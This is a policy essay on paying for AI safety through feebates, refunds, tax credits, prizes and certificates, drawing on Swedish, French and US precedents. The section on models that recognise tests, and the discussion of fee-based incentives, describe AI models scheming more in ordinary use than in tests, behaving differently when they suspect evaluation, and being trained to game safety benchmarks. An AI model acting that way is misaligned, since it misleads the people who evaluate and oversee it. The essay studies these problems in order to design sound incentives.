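With a feebate, the government also doesn't need to define safety research. Developer C could lower its fee with better filters, a less dangerous model or stricter checks on its customers, and the government would not need to know what any of these cost. It would have to measure the risk instead, which may be harder.

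### The weakness in a market with few developers

Suppose Developer A removes one unit of risk. Its fee falls by $1 million, which also shrinks the refund pool by $1 million. Because A receives half of the pool, its refund falls by $500,000. It therefore gains only $500,000 from removing the risk, half of what the government intended.

A developer with a share *s* of total output gets back that share of its own fee, so its marginal fee is *t*(1 − *s*), which is $700,000 for B and $800,000 for C. A monopolist would get back everything it paid and have no reason to reduce its risk, as Fischer pointed out in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues* (2003).

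The unequal incentives also waste money. A would turn down a safeguard that removed a unit of risk for $600,000, while C would buy one that did the same for $750,000.

The government could correct for this by charging each developer *t*/(1 − *s*). A would pay $2 million per unit of risk, B about $1.43 million and C $1.25 million, and each would then gain the full $1 million from removing a unit. But A, the largest developer, would pay the highest rate even though it is also the safest in this example. The rates would also have to change whenever market shares changed.

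Fischer prefers a fixed refund when firms have large market shares. In the example, the government would announce in advance a refund of $1 million per unit of output. Developer A would receive $50 million however much it reduced its risk, so it would keep the full saving on its fee. However, the budget may no longer balance. If all three developers cut their risk by 20 percent, the government would collect $80 million and pay out $100 million.

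A fixed refund also lets a developer share safety methods without losing money. When refunds come out of a shared pool, a developer's refund shrinks if it helps its rivals reduce their risk. If A published a method that let C remove 10 units of risk, the pool would shrink by $10 million and A's refund by $5 million. A might still sell the method, since C would gain $8 million from using it, but A would have a reason not to give it away. A subsidy for published safety research is meant to encourage this kind of sharing.

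### The Swedish charge on nitrogen oxides

Sweden introduced a refunded charge on nitrogen oxide emissions in 1992. Nitrogen oxides are gases from burning fuel that contribute to acid rain and respiratory disease. *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) reports that plants paid 40 kronor, about $5, for each kilogram they emitted. The government later raised the rate to 50 kronor to make up for inflation.

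The charge first applied to about 200 plants that each produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of useful energy a year. By 1997 the government had lowered the threshold to 25 GWh, which raised the number to about 400. The plants included power stations, paper mills, chemical works and waste incinerators. Cement works, refineries and several other industries were exempt because of concerns about their costs.

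Every plant had to measure its emissions continuously because the amount of nitrogen oxides depends on constantly changing conditions inside the boiler. The equipment cost each plant between 140,000 and 193,000 kronor a year, which was too much for small plants. Charging only the large plants would have put them at a disadvantage, and the refund was partly meant to prevent this. The refund also made a high charge acceptable to industry.

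The environmental agency kept less than 1 percent of the revenue for administration and returned the rest in proportion to the useful energy each plant produced. In 1992 the average plant emitted 407 kilograms per GWh, so the refund was about 16,300 kronor per GWh. A plant that emitted 300 kilograms per GWh paid 12,000 kronor per GWh and gained about 4,300 after the refund.

Average emissions per GWh fell by 40 percent in about three years, and by 2007 they had fallen by half, to 205 kilograms. The true improvement may have been slightly larger, because the smaller plants that joined later had higher emission rates. Total emissions stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year, while the energy produced by the regulated plants rose by 77 percent, partly because more plants were regulated.

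These figures have no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened without the charge. Sweden had also set emission limits for individual plants in 1988, but most plants cut their emissions well below those limits, which the limits alone gave them no reason to do. A rough comparison is a French charge from 1990, which was set at about 1 percent of Sweden's rate and did not require continuous measurement. Researchers found that it had no effect on emissions.

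The weakness of a shared refund hardly mattered in Sweden. No owner ever produced more than 12 percent of the energy, so every plant faced at least 88 percent of the full charge. The AI industry is much closer to the example with three developers than to Sweden.

About a third of the early reductions cost the plants little or nothing, because the new measurements let engineers adjust the boilers to emit less. But plants did not always cut emissions as much as the charge justified. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that chemical and food plants could have minimised their costs by cutting emissions to about 100 kilograms per GWh, but in 1996 they still emitted 235. Energy was a side issue for these companies, and managers may have had more urgent concerns. An AI developer might likewise neglect a fee that is small compared with its other costs.

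### The French scheme for new cars

France used a fixed schedule instead of a shared pool. From January 2008, people who bought a new car received a rebate or paid a fee that depended on its carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre. In the original schedule, as given in Durrmeyer (2021), *Winners and Losers*, the rebate was €1,000 for cars that emitted 100 grams or less, the fee rose to €2,600 for cars above 250 grams, and cars between 130 and 160 grams had neither.

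The government expected the fees to cover the rebates. Instead, the scheme cost it €294 million in 2008 and €626 million in 2009. Fuel prices had risen, and low-emission cars were more popular than officials had predicted.

The schedule also had steps that carmakers could exploit. Cutting a car's emissions from 121 grams to 120 raised its rebate from €200 to €700. According to *Practical lessons in vehicle efficiency policy*, by the transport research group ICCT, manufacturers learned to design cars that tested just below each step. This probably made the later losses worse, but it cannot explain much of the loss in 2008, because the government announced the scheme only weeks before it began and manufacturers had no time to redesign their cars.

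France then adjusted the schedule every year and made the steps smaller. In 2017 it replaced most of the steps on the fee side with a continuous line, so that each additional gram raised the fee. The ICCT found that these adjustments made the budget more stable.

The effect on emissions was modest at first. Durrmeyer compared the 2008 market with a simulation of it without the scheme, and estimated that the scheme lowered the average emissions of new cars by 1.6 percent. But people bought more cars, so total emissions from new cars rose. Overall emissions could still have fallen if the extra cars replaced older, dirtier ones. The fee did not cover nitrogen oxides or soot, and average emissions of both rose because the scheme favoured diesel cars.

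Much of the rebate money now goes to people who would have bought an electric car anyway. *The eco-bonus-malus scheme* (2026), an evaluation by the French policy institute IPP, used registrations from 2022 and 2023 and found that they made up about 80 percent of electric-car buyers. The fee reduced emissions per kilometre more than the rebate did.

An AI scheme with a fixed refund could overspend in the same way if developers became safer faster than the government expected. The government could instead base each year's refund on the previous year's average risk, but this would bring back most of the weakness of a shared pool. Developer A would save $1 million by removing a unit of risk this year but lose $500,000 of next year's refund, which is worth about $455,000 today at a 10 percent discount rate. Announcing several years of falling refunds in advance would be better, because no developer's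 own progress could change them.

### Measuring risk and output in AI

No instrument can measure the risk from an AI model the way a chimney sensor measures nitrogen oxides, so the government would have to base the fee on something it can observe.

Computing power is the easiest thing to charge a fee on. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists computer equipment among the things governments could tax. A fee on computing would reward developers for training smaller or more efficient models, but not for adding safeguards. Two developers that used the same number of chips would pay the same fee even if only one blocked dangerous requests. Safety teams would also pay the fee on chips they used for experiments.

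Test results measure the risk more directly. Suppose independent testers send each model 1,000 requests for help with serious crimes. One model helps with 10 of them and another with 40. If the models are equally capable and popular, the second developer would pay four times as much. This rewards better safeguards against misuse, but a developer could also lower its fee by training the model to recognise the test or to refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. The fee would therefore depend on the tests being reliable, which is a problem for any scheme that pays for results.

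A fee could instead depend on how well a developer protects its model weights, as judged by a security inspector. This would reward isolated machines and tighter access controls. But a developer with excellent security could still sell a model that helps its customers commit crimes. If inspectors gave only a few broad grades, developers would also have a reason to do just enough to reach the next grade, as French carmakers did.

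Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, and charging for them would reward developers for fixing whatever went wrong. The charge would work best for frequent failures, but customers already give developers a reason to fix those. A developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year has a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years, so it would usually pay no more than a safe developer. A fee on reported incidents would also discourage reporting, unless the penalty for hiding an incident were much larger than the fee.

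The best measures to base the fee on are therefore test results for misuse and inspections for theft. Charging for each separately would be better than combining them, because with a single score a developer could make up for weak misuse filters with strong protection against theft.

The refund requires a measure of output too. Swedish paper mills and power stations make different products, but both produce useful energy. AI developers have no equally good common measure. If the refund depended on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, a developer could collect more by making its models write longer answers. Revenue is harder to inflate, but a company that puts AI into its search engine or office software would have to decide how much of its revenue came from AI. Computing power would not work if the fee also depended on it, because each developer's refund would then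 equal its fee.

### Paying refunds for output or for safeguards

A refund based on output encourages developers to expand. In the example, A creates 0.4 units of risk for each unit of output, below the average of 1. If it expanded from 50 units to 60 at the same rate of risk, its net refund would rise from $30 million to about $32.7 million. Total risk would increase by 4 units if the extra output went to new customers. If it went to customers who switched from C, which creates 2.5 units of risk for each unit of output, total risk would fall by 21 units.

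This encouragement mattered little in Sweden. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, estimated that an ordinary tax at the same rate would have reduced output by only 2 to 3 percent. It could matter more in AI if the fee were large compared with the cost of running a model, or if faster deployment were itself dangerous.

Norway refunds the money from its nitrogen oxide fee to companies according to what they spend on reducing emissions. Hagem, Hoel and Sterner (2020), in *Refunding Emission Payments*, compare this with the Swedish method. A company that buys a filter in Norway pays less in fees and gets back part of the filter's cost, so the government can reach an emissions target with a lower fee than an ordinary tax would need. The Swedish method needs a higher fee than an ordinary tax, because companies lose part of their refund if they reduce output.

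A Norwegian-style refund could lead developers to buy safeguards that are not worth their cost. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would remove 0.8 units of risk. At a fee of $1 million per unit, it would save the developer only $800,000, so the developer should not buy it. If the government also refunded a quarter of the cost, the fee savings and refund would total $1.05 million, and the developer would buy it.

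When there are few developers, the refund also gives a company less incentive to spend more on safeguards as its share of the refund grows. Suppose companies A and B each spend $120 million on approved safeguards and C spends $160 million. The $100 million in fees covers a quarter of the total. But if C spends one more dollar, it gets back only about 15 cents, because its extra claim lowers the refund per dollar for everyone, including C. Hagem and colleagues leave this effect out of their model by assuming that every firm is small.

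The larger problem for AI is that Norway's method works only if the government can tell which spending reduces risk. Using it for AI would therefore bring back the disputes over relabelling that a refund based on output avoids, and the government would still have to measure risk to charge the fee.

A compromise would be to base the refund on output but pay it only to developers with certain safeguards, such as isolated storage for model weights and round-the-clock monitoring for misuse. An inspector can check for these without asking what they cost. If A failed the inspection, it would lose its $50 million refund. The government should keep that money, since sharing it among the other developers would give them a reason to want A to fail.

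### Taking back tax benefits

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose spending the tax benefits recovered from unsafe developers on public safety work rather than on payments to safer companies. According to a summary on Arbel's website, the 2025 draft also proposed tax surcharges for AI that endangers the public and limited its customer credit to AI products with a safety certificate. Together, the surcharge and credit would have resembled the French car scheme.

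Spending the fee revenue on public AI safety work avoids the problems of a shared refund, under which a developer gets back part of its own penalty and loses money when a rival becomes safer. The work could also benefit every developer if the government published the results.

But the amount a developer stands to lose depends on its past tax benefits, which have little to do with the harm it might cause. Suppose two developers each have a 5 percent chance of a serious failure. If one has received $100 million in benefits and the other $10 million, their expected losses from recapture are $5 million and $500,000. Halving the risk would reduce the first developer's expected loss by $2.5 million and the second's by only $250,000, even if their failures would do equal damage. A developer that has never made a profit might have no benefits to return, although the government could cancel its unused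 credits.

Recapture would also be an unreliable source of income. It raises money only after something goes wrong, so a public safety programme would need other funding in years when nothing does.

### Data centre tax breaks with conditions

Congress could also remove a tax break from every AI company and give it back to those that meet a standard. The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would do this with an environmental standard. Under the bill, companies could not deduct the full cost of a new AI data centre's equipment in the first year unless the building had a Gold or Platinum certificate from LEED, a rating system for green buildings, or met an equivalent federal standard.

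Under the bill, a data centre counts as an AI data centre if it has at least one graphics processor and uses at least 20 percent of its capacity for AI. Most data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they use AI, would have to report their water and electricity use each year. An operator that knowingly failed to report could be fined up to $100,000 a day. The bill has no requirements for AI safety.

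The certificate could be valuable. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of equipment and would otherwise deduct the cost in equal parts over five years. At a 21 percent tax rate and a 10 percent discount rate, deducting the full cost at once is worth about $350 million more. A 25 percent credit would pay the same amount on $1.4 billion of safety research.

Congress could replace the green-building certificate with a safety certificate. This would work best for physical security, because an inspector can check a data centre's locks, networks and staff access. It would work less well for model behaviour, because a developer can train a model in one building and run it in many others. The certificate would also be worth little to a developer with no taxable income, and it would not reward developers for exceeding the standard.

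Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has proposed a broader plan without such an exception. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), published in August, would end immediate deductions and some other tax breaks for new data centres. It would also tax operators' revenue at a low single-digit rate, exempting small operators and most equipment in use before 2024. The draft bill that followed in October would also remove research credits for data centres, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

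Wyden wants to use the money mainly to help workers whom AI displaces. A careful developer and a careless one with the same revenue would pay the same tax, so the plan gives no direct incentive for safety.

The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours letting businesses deduct investments immediately, opposes both plans. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (2026), its analysts Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, or $18.2 billion after allowing for a slightly smaller economy. The $29.9 billion estimate assumes that 10 percent of the data centres would earn the certificate and that half would meet the 20 percent test for AI use. Other assumptions give estimates from $17.5 billion to about $46.6 billion.

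Most of this revenue is tax that companies would otherwise pay later. The estimate starts at $6.9 billion in 2027 and turns slightly negative from 2034, as companies take the deductions that the bill delayed. Warner's bill would therefore be a poor source of permanent funding for safety work.

Lautz and colleagues object that the bill does not explain how to measure the 20 percent of AI use, and that both plans would complicate the tax code and could push investment abroad. They also argue that existing taxes will already collect a share of the profits from AI. But they estimate that the long-run economic damage from Warner's bill would be small, at less than 0.05 percent of the economy. Their objection to Wyden's revenue tax is stronger, because the tax ignores costs. A 4 percent tax on revenue would take 40 percent of the profit of a company with a 10 percent margin, and twice the profit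 of one with a 2 percent margin.

The Chesapeake Bay Foundation, an environmental charity, welcomed Warner's incentive for more efficient buildings. Public Citizen, a consumer group, backs Wyden's proposal to remove the tax breaks and has asked for an official estimate of how much money that would raise.

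## Paying for verified results instead of spending

A feebate requires a measure of each developer's risk. With a good measure of safety, a government could also pay developers for what their safety work achieves, regardless of what they spent on it. Prizes and purchase commitments work this way, and a tax credit can too.

Suppose a developer wants to build a tool that detects deception in AI models. The project costs $10 million and has a 40 percent chance of working. A 25 percent credit on spending pays $2.5 million whether or not the tool works. A payment of $6.25 million made only if the tool works costs the government the same on average.

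Relabelling chatbot training as safety research doesn't produce a working tool, so the developer can't use it to raise the payment. The developer also has more reason to avoid waste, because it bears the full cost of every wasted dollar, whereas under the credit the government bears a quarter.

In exchange, the developer takes on more risk. If the project fails, it loses the full $10 million instead of $7.5 million, and it has to finance the whole project before it receives anything. A frontier developer can afford this, but a small research group may not be able to. The government also must be able to tell whether the tool works.

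### Rewarding only what can be measured

Strong rewards for work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that isn't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

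Suppose a safety team faces the same choice, dividing its time between improving a model's score on a standard test of dangerous requests and looking for dangers that nobody has thought of. The government can measure only the test score. Without a bonus, the team works 10 hours a day and splits them equally. If the benefit to the public is the product of the hours spent on the two tasks, it is 5 × 5, or 25. A bonus for the test score might lead the team to work 12 hours, all of them on the test, which would reduce the benefit to 12 × 0, or zero.

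This example assumes that the measured task is worthless without the other, and that an hour on either is equally tiring. Under similar assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is better than any bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

In less extreme cases, a small reward is best. If the government can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, their model implies that the best reward for an extra unit of the measured task is

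*B*₁ − *dB*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value of that unit, *B*₂ is the value of a unit of the unmeasured task, and *d* is how much of the unmeasured task the extra unit displaces. If *B*₁ is $1 million, *B*₂ is $1.5 million and *d* is 0.5, the best reward is $250,000, a quarter of *B*₁. If *d* is more than two thirds, the government should pay nothing. But if the tasks help each other, *d* is negative and the reward should be more than $1 million.

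### Safety benchmarks and general capability

The obvious results to pay for are scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these scores measure safety or just general capability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which they used as a single capability score, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

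| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, as a test of methods for supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
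| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the correlation between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 82 percent. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. If the government had paid for higher ETHICS scores, a developer could have collected the money by training a larger model it already planned to build.

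The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject being measured. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a 96 percent correlation with the model's accuracy, and the other had only a 20 percent correlation.

These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. They also don't show that work on truthfulness is useless, since a developer might make a given model more truthful without making it more capable. The government could pay only for the part of a score that capability doesn't explain. If equally capable models average 80 points and one scores 86, the government would pay for 6 points. But this would reward developers for making their models look less capable than they are.

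Later work suggests that a safety test's link with capability depends on what the test measures and how it is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with scores on a standard knowledge test. When Wang and colleagues counted only how often the model recognised harmless records, the correlation fell to 0.16.

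A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69 on R-Judge's main score, higher than five of the 21 real models, although it can't tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Which models came out safest also depended on the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B did best of 18 models at not carrying out harmful tasks, but worst at recognising harmless records. The benchmarks test different things, so this doesn't make any of them wrong, but the choice of benchmark would decide which developer got paid.

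*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by more than greater capability alone would predict. Targeted work can therefore produce results worth paying for, if the test can detect them.

### Models that recognise tests

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use. Research in 2025 showed that leading models could often tell tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect judgement earns 1. For each of the three developers of closed models in the study, the newest model did better than its predecessors.

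These models were answering a direct question. It is harder to establish whether a model notices a test without being asked and acts on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24 percent of dangerous tasks when it suspected a test and 39 percent when it didn't, but the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on the outcome. According to research summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effect varies in size and direction between models.

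If a model behaves differently when tested, even occasionally, a payment could reward a result that doesn't hold in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, below a limit of 10 percent, but in 25 percent of ordinary use. Running the same test more often would only measure the 5 percent more precisely. The auditor would have to compare the model's behaviour in settings that look like tests and settings that look like ordinary use.

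Like a fee based on test results, a payment could make the problem worse by rewarding developers for training their models to behave well only in the tests used to set the payment.

### How many unsafe systems get a certificate

Suppose developers submit 100 AI systems for a safety certificate that comes with a payment, and half of the systems are safe. The test passes 90 percent of safe systems and 30 percent of unsafe ones. That means 45 safe systems and 15 unsafe ones pass, so a quarter of the systems that qualify for payment are unsafe.

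The result is worse if developers can try again without changing anything. An unsafe system has a 70 percent chance of failing one attempt but only a 49 percent chance of failing both of two attempts. The table assumes that attempts are independent and that developers keep trying until they pass or run out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Unsafe share of those paid |
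|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| 2 | 49.5 | 25.5 | 34% |
| 3 | 50 | 32.9 | 40% |
| 5 | 50 | 41.6 | 45% |
| 10 | 50 | 48.6 | 49% |

After ten attempts, nearly every developer has a certificate, so it provides almost no information. Retries do less harm if the same flaw gives the same result each time, and they are useful if the developer fixes the system between attempts.

The share of passing systems that are unsafe also depends on the mix of applicants. If the payment attracted many careless developers and only 20 of the 100 systems were safe, 18 safe systems and 24 unsafe ones would pass on the first attempt. If test recognition raised the pass rate of unsafe systems from 30 to 60 percent, the unsafe share of passing systems in the original example would rise from 25 to 40 percent.

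Requiring every system to pass two independent tests would reduce the share of certified systems that are unsafe to 10 percent, but it would also reject 19 percent of safe systems. Another remedy is to charge for each attempt. If the certificate is worth $1 million, an attempt is worth $900,000 on average to the developer of a safe system and $300,000 to the developer of an unsafe one. A $400,000 fee would therefore deter only the developer of the unsafe system, if it knows the system is unsafe.

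### The carbon capture credit

The United States already has a large tax credit that pays for each verified unit of a result. Section 45Q of the Internal Revenue Code, which dates from 2008, pays companies to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground or use it in products. According to GAO's *Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the credit is generally $85 a tonne for gas captured at a factory or power station and $180 for gas captured from the air. Companies must meet rules on wages and apprenticeships to get these rates, and can claim the credit for 12 years. At the $85 rate, a factory that stores 100,000 tonnes a year earns $8.5 million in annual credits regardless of how much it spends.

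To claim the carbon oxide tax credit, companies that store the gas purely for disposal need a site-monitoring plan approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For years, the IRS's manual did not tell its examiners to coordinate with the EPA. A letter from the Treasury's tax inspector general, printed in Tax Notes' *TIGTA Says Numerous Improper Carbon Oxide Credits Claimed* (2020), shows that ten taxpayers had claimed 99.9 percent of the credits since 2010, worth over $1 billion. They claimed $894 million of that amount without an approved plan, although the EPA lists every approved plan on its website. The IRS had disallowed about $531 million.

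A missing plan shows that nobody had approved the method of checking, but it doesn't prove that the gas escaped. The IRS's response reassured supporters of the credit. Keith Tracy, the president of a carbon dioxide company, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Treasury watchdog finds hundreds of millions in improperly claimed carbon capture tax credits* that a few cheats don't make the incentive a bad one. Critics think the checks are still too weak. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Five Fast Facts about Oversight of the 45Q Tax Credit* (2024) objects that the EPA doesn't require consistent methods or timelines in the plans.

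The IRS now makes companies submit their approved plan with the claim. But in September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the reporting programme that the IRS uses to check how much gas they stored. In December the IRS said that an independent engineer or geologist could certify the 2025 reports if the EPA's reporting system was unavailable. A later notice extended this to future years and to reports of leaks, according to White & Case's *IRS expands and extends safe harbor for reporting storage of carbon oxide*. Steptoe's *Treasury expands and extends section 45Q Subpart RR safe harbor* notes that the notice doesn't create a new way to approve monitoring plans. A credit for verified results can therefore continue to be paid after the public system for verifying them ends.

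Thorough checking can also burden companies. A company that turns captured carbon dioxide into products must first show how much of the gas it has kept out of the atmosphere compared with ordinary production. By January 2026, the IRS had approved 26 of 54 initial requests and rejected 22. A company whose request fails usually has to resubmit it and go to the back of the queue.

Verification also doesn't show additionality, meaning whether the credit caused the storage. Oil companies were already injecting carbon dioxide underground to force out oil before the credit existed, and about half of the facilities that capture the gas at its source still supply it for this purpose. A company can collect $85 for verifiably storing a tonne it would have stored anyway. GAO found that no agency is responsible for assessing how well the credit achieves its goals.

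### A credit for buyers of certified AI

AI safety has no uniform unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same wherever a company stores it. One alternative is to certify whole products and pay the people who buy them. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit" for businesses and individuals that subscribe to certified AI services. In Arbel's example, a business is choosing between two suppliers, only one of which comes with a 10 percent tax credit per token. A business that spends $1 million a year would save $100,000 by choosing the certified service, and the other supplier would have to cut its price by 10 percent to match.

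The certificate would cover resistance to attack and to deceptive alignment (in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims), interpretable reasoning, and safeguards against autonomous misuse. The 2025 draft called this an "AI Reliability Credit" and gave bias and data protection as examples of what to certify, according to the summary on Arbel's website. The new list better matches the harms that customers have little reason to pay to prevent. Arbel accepts that a full set of criteria doesn't exist yet, and would start with basic requirements and update them once or twice a year.

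Unlike a research credit, the buyers' credit would be worth as much to a developer with losses as to a profitable one, because the customer claims it. It would also benefit foreign developers that sell to Americans.

The credit would be expensive, though. If half of Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from customers who could claim it, the credit would cost $850 million for that quarter alone. A 25 percent credit on a $40 million safety budget would cost $10 million a year. With so much money at stake, developers would have a strong reason to do whatever it took to pass the test. Once every leading service had a certificate, the credit would subsidise AI use in general without favouring safer suppliers, until the criteria became stricter.

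Arbel's model is the American tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, vehicles and building systems. Arbel says that Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to qualify, but doesn't give figures for the effect. However, Houde and Aldy (2017) found that most buyers who claimed American rebates for efficient appliances would have bought a qualifying appliance anyway. Many of them had delayed the purchase by a few weeks to get the money.

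Appliance labels have also had trouble with fakes. In 2010, congressional investigators submitted 20 invented products to Energy Star, the government's efficiency label, and obtained certificates for 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme then began to require independent testing. This worked well for refrigerators because a laboratory can plug one in and measure the electricity it uses, but deceptive alignment is harder to measure. Unlike a refrigerator, an AI service may also change many times a year after the test, as its developer updates it.

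### Which results could earn a payment now

The table compares four results that a government might pay for.

| Result | How to verify it | Main way to cheat | Ready for payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability found and fixed | Repeat the attack before and after the repair | Creating flaws, or splitting one into several | Yes, for outside finders |
| A reproducible evaluation tool | Have another team run it | Producing tools that nobody needs | Yes, in stages |
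| A passed outside audit | Review the auditor's evidence | Training for the test, or choosing a lenient auditor | Only for security inspections |
| A year without serious incidents | Check incident records | Hiding incidents | No |

A repaired vulnerability is the easiest result to verify, because a reviewer can check that an attack works before the repair and fails afterwards. The payment should not go to the developer that created the flaw. If each repair earned $50,000 and cost $20,000, the developer would make $30,000 from every flaw it left in its product and later repaired. Outside researchers do not build the product, so they could not profit this way, but reviewers would still have to group related flaws and pay more for serious ones.

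EvalDetectBench is a reproducible evaluation tool because Li and colleagues released its code and data, which lets other researchers run it on new models and tests. But a reproducible tool can still be misleading. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of the tested models could change depending on which AI model produced the real-use records, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that several widely cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent checks. The government could pay part of the reward when another team reproduces the results, and the rest a year later if the tool has held up and other developers are using it.

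An outside audit is a weaker basis for payment because an honest auditor may be unable to reach a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. If only a pass earned money, developers would avoid evaluators who were willing to withhold a verdict. The government could instead help pay for the audit whatever the outcome, as long as the developer published it. Paying for a pass makes more sense for physical security, since the locks on a server room work the same way whether or not they are being inspected.

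A bonus for a year without serious incidents would have the same weaknesses as a fee on incidents, and it would have to be very large to change a developer's decisions. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut a developer's annual risk of a serious incident from 5 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard would raise the developer's chance of earning the bonus by only 4 percentage points, so the bonus would have to be at least $250 million to justify buying the safeguard on its own.

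Payments for vulnerabilities and tools could still draw researchers away from work that is harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks to another. The government could pay outside testers for each flaw they find and fund open-ended research separately, so researchers wouldn't give up a bonus by looking for dangers that nobody can measure yet.

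## Grants, prizes and purchase commitments compared with credits

A government that wants open-ended safety research can fund it with a grant and choose the work itself. Under a tax credit, the developer chooses the work and will favour research it can profit from.

Suppose a developer is considering two interpretability projects that cost $10 million each. A study of errors in its coding assistant would be worth $9 million to the developer and $2 million to everyone else. A search for signs of deception in all large models would be worth $2 million to the developer and $30 million to everyone else. A 25 percent credit lowers the developer's cost to $7.5 million per project, so the developer does the coding study but not the search for deception. It would do the search only if the credit were above 80 percent, but a $10 million grant could pay for the search in full.

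The grant is better only if the government can tell which project is more valuable. The government needs to know less to offer a prize or a purchase commitment, because it describes the result it wants and leaves the method to others. The table compares these instruments with a credit. The purchase commitment is an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price, if the product meets a set standard.

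| | Tax credit | Grant | Prize | Advance market commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the project? | The developer | The funder, from researchers' proposals | Entrants, within the funder's goal | Companies, within the buyer's standard |
| Who bears the cost of failure? | Mostly the developer | Mostly the funder | Entrants | Companies |
| When does the money arrive? | After the tax return, or years later | During the work | After success | On delivery |
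| Who owns the result? | The developer | Usually the researcher | Usually the winner | The company, which accepts a price limit |

A funder that wants every developer to use a safety tool has to make the tool's release a condition of the money, because public funding doesn't automatically make a result public. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities and small companies can own what they invent with federal grants, although the government gets a free licence. Under the federal prize law, the government needs an entrant's written consent to acquire any rights.

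The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made good use of both prizes and upfront funding in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. The winners received $4 million, and the finalists agreed to release their systems for anyone to use. DARPA had also given seven small companies $1 million each to prepare, because they might not have been able to afford to enter with only the chance of a prize.

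### The British grants

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The fund had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

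A developer would probably not choose several of the projects for a tax credit, because any developer could use the results and none could easily keep them to itself. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

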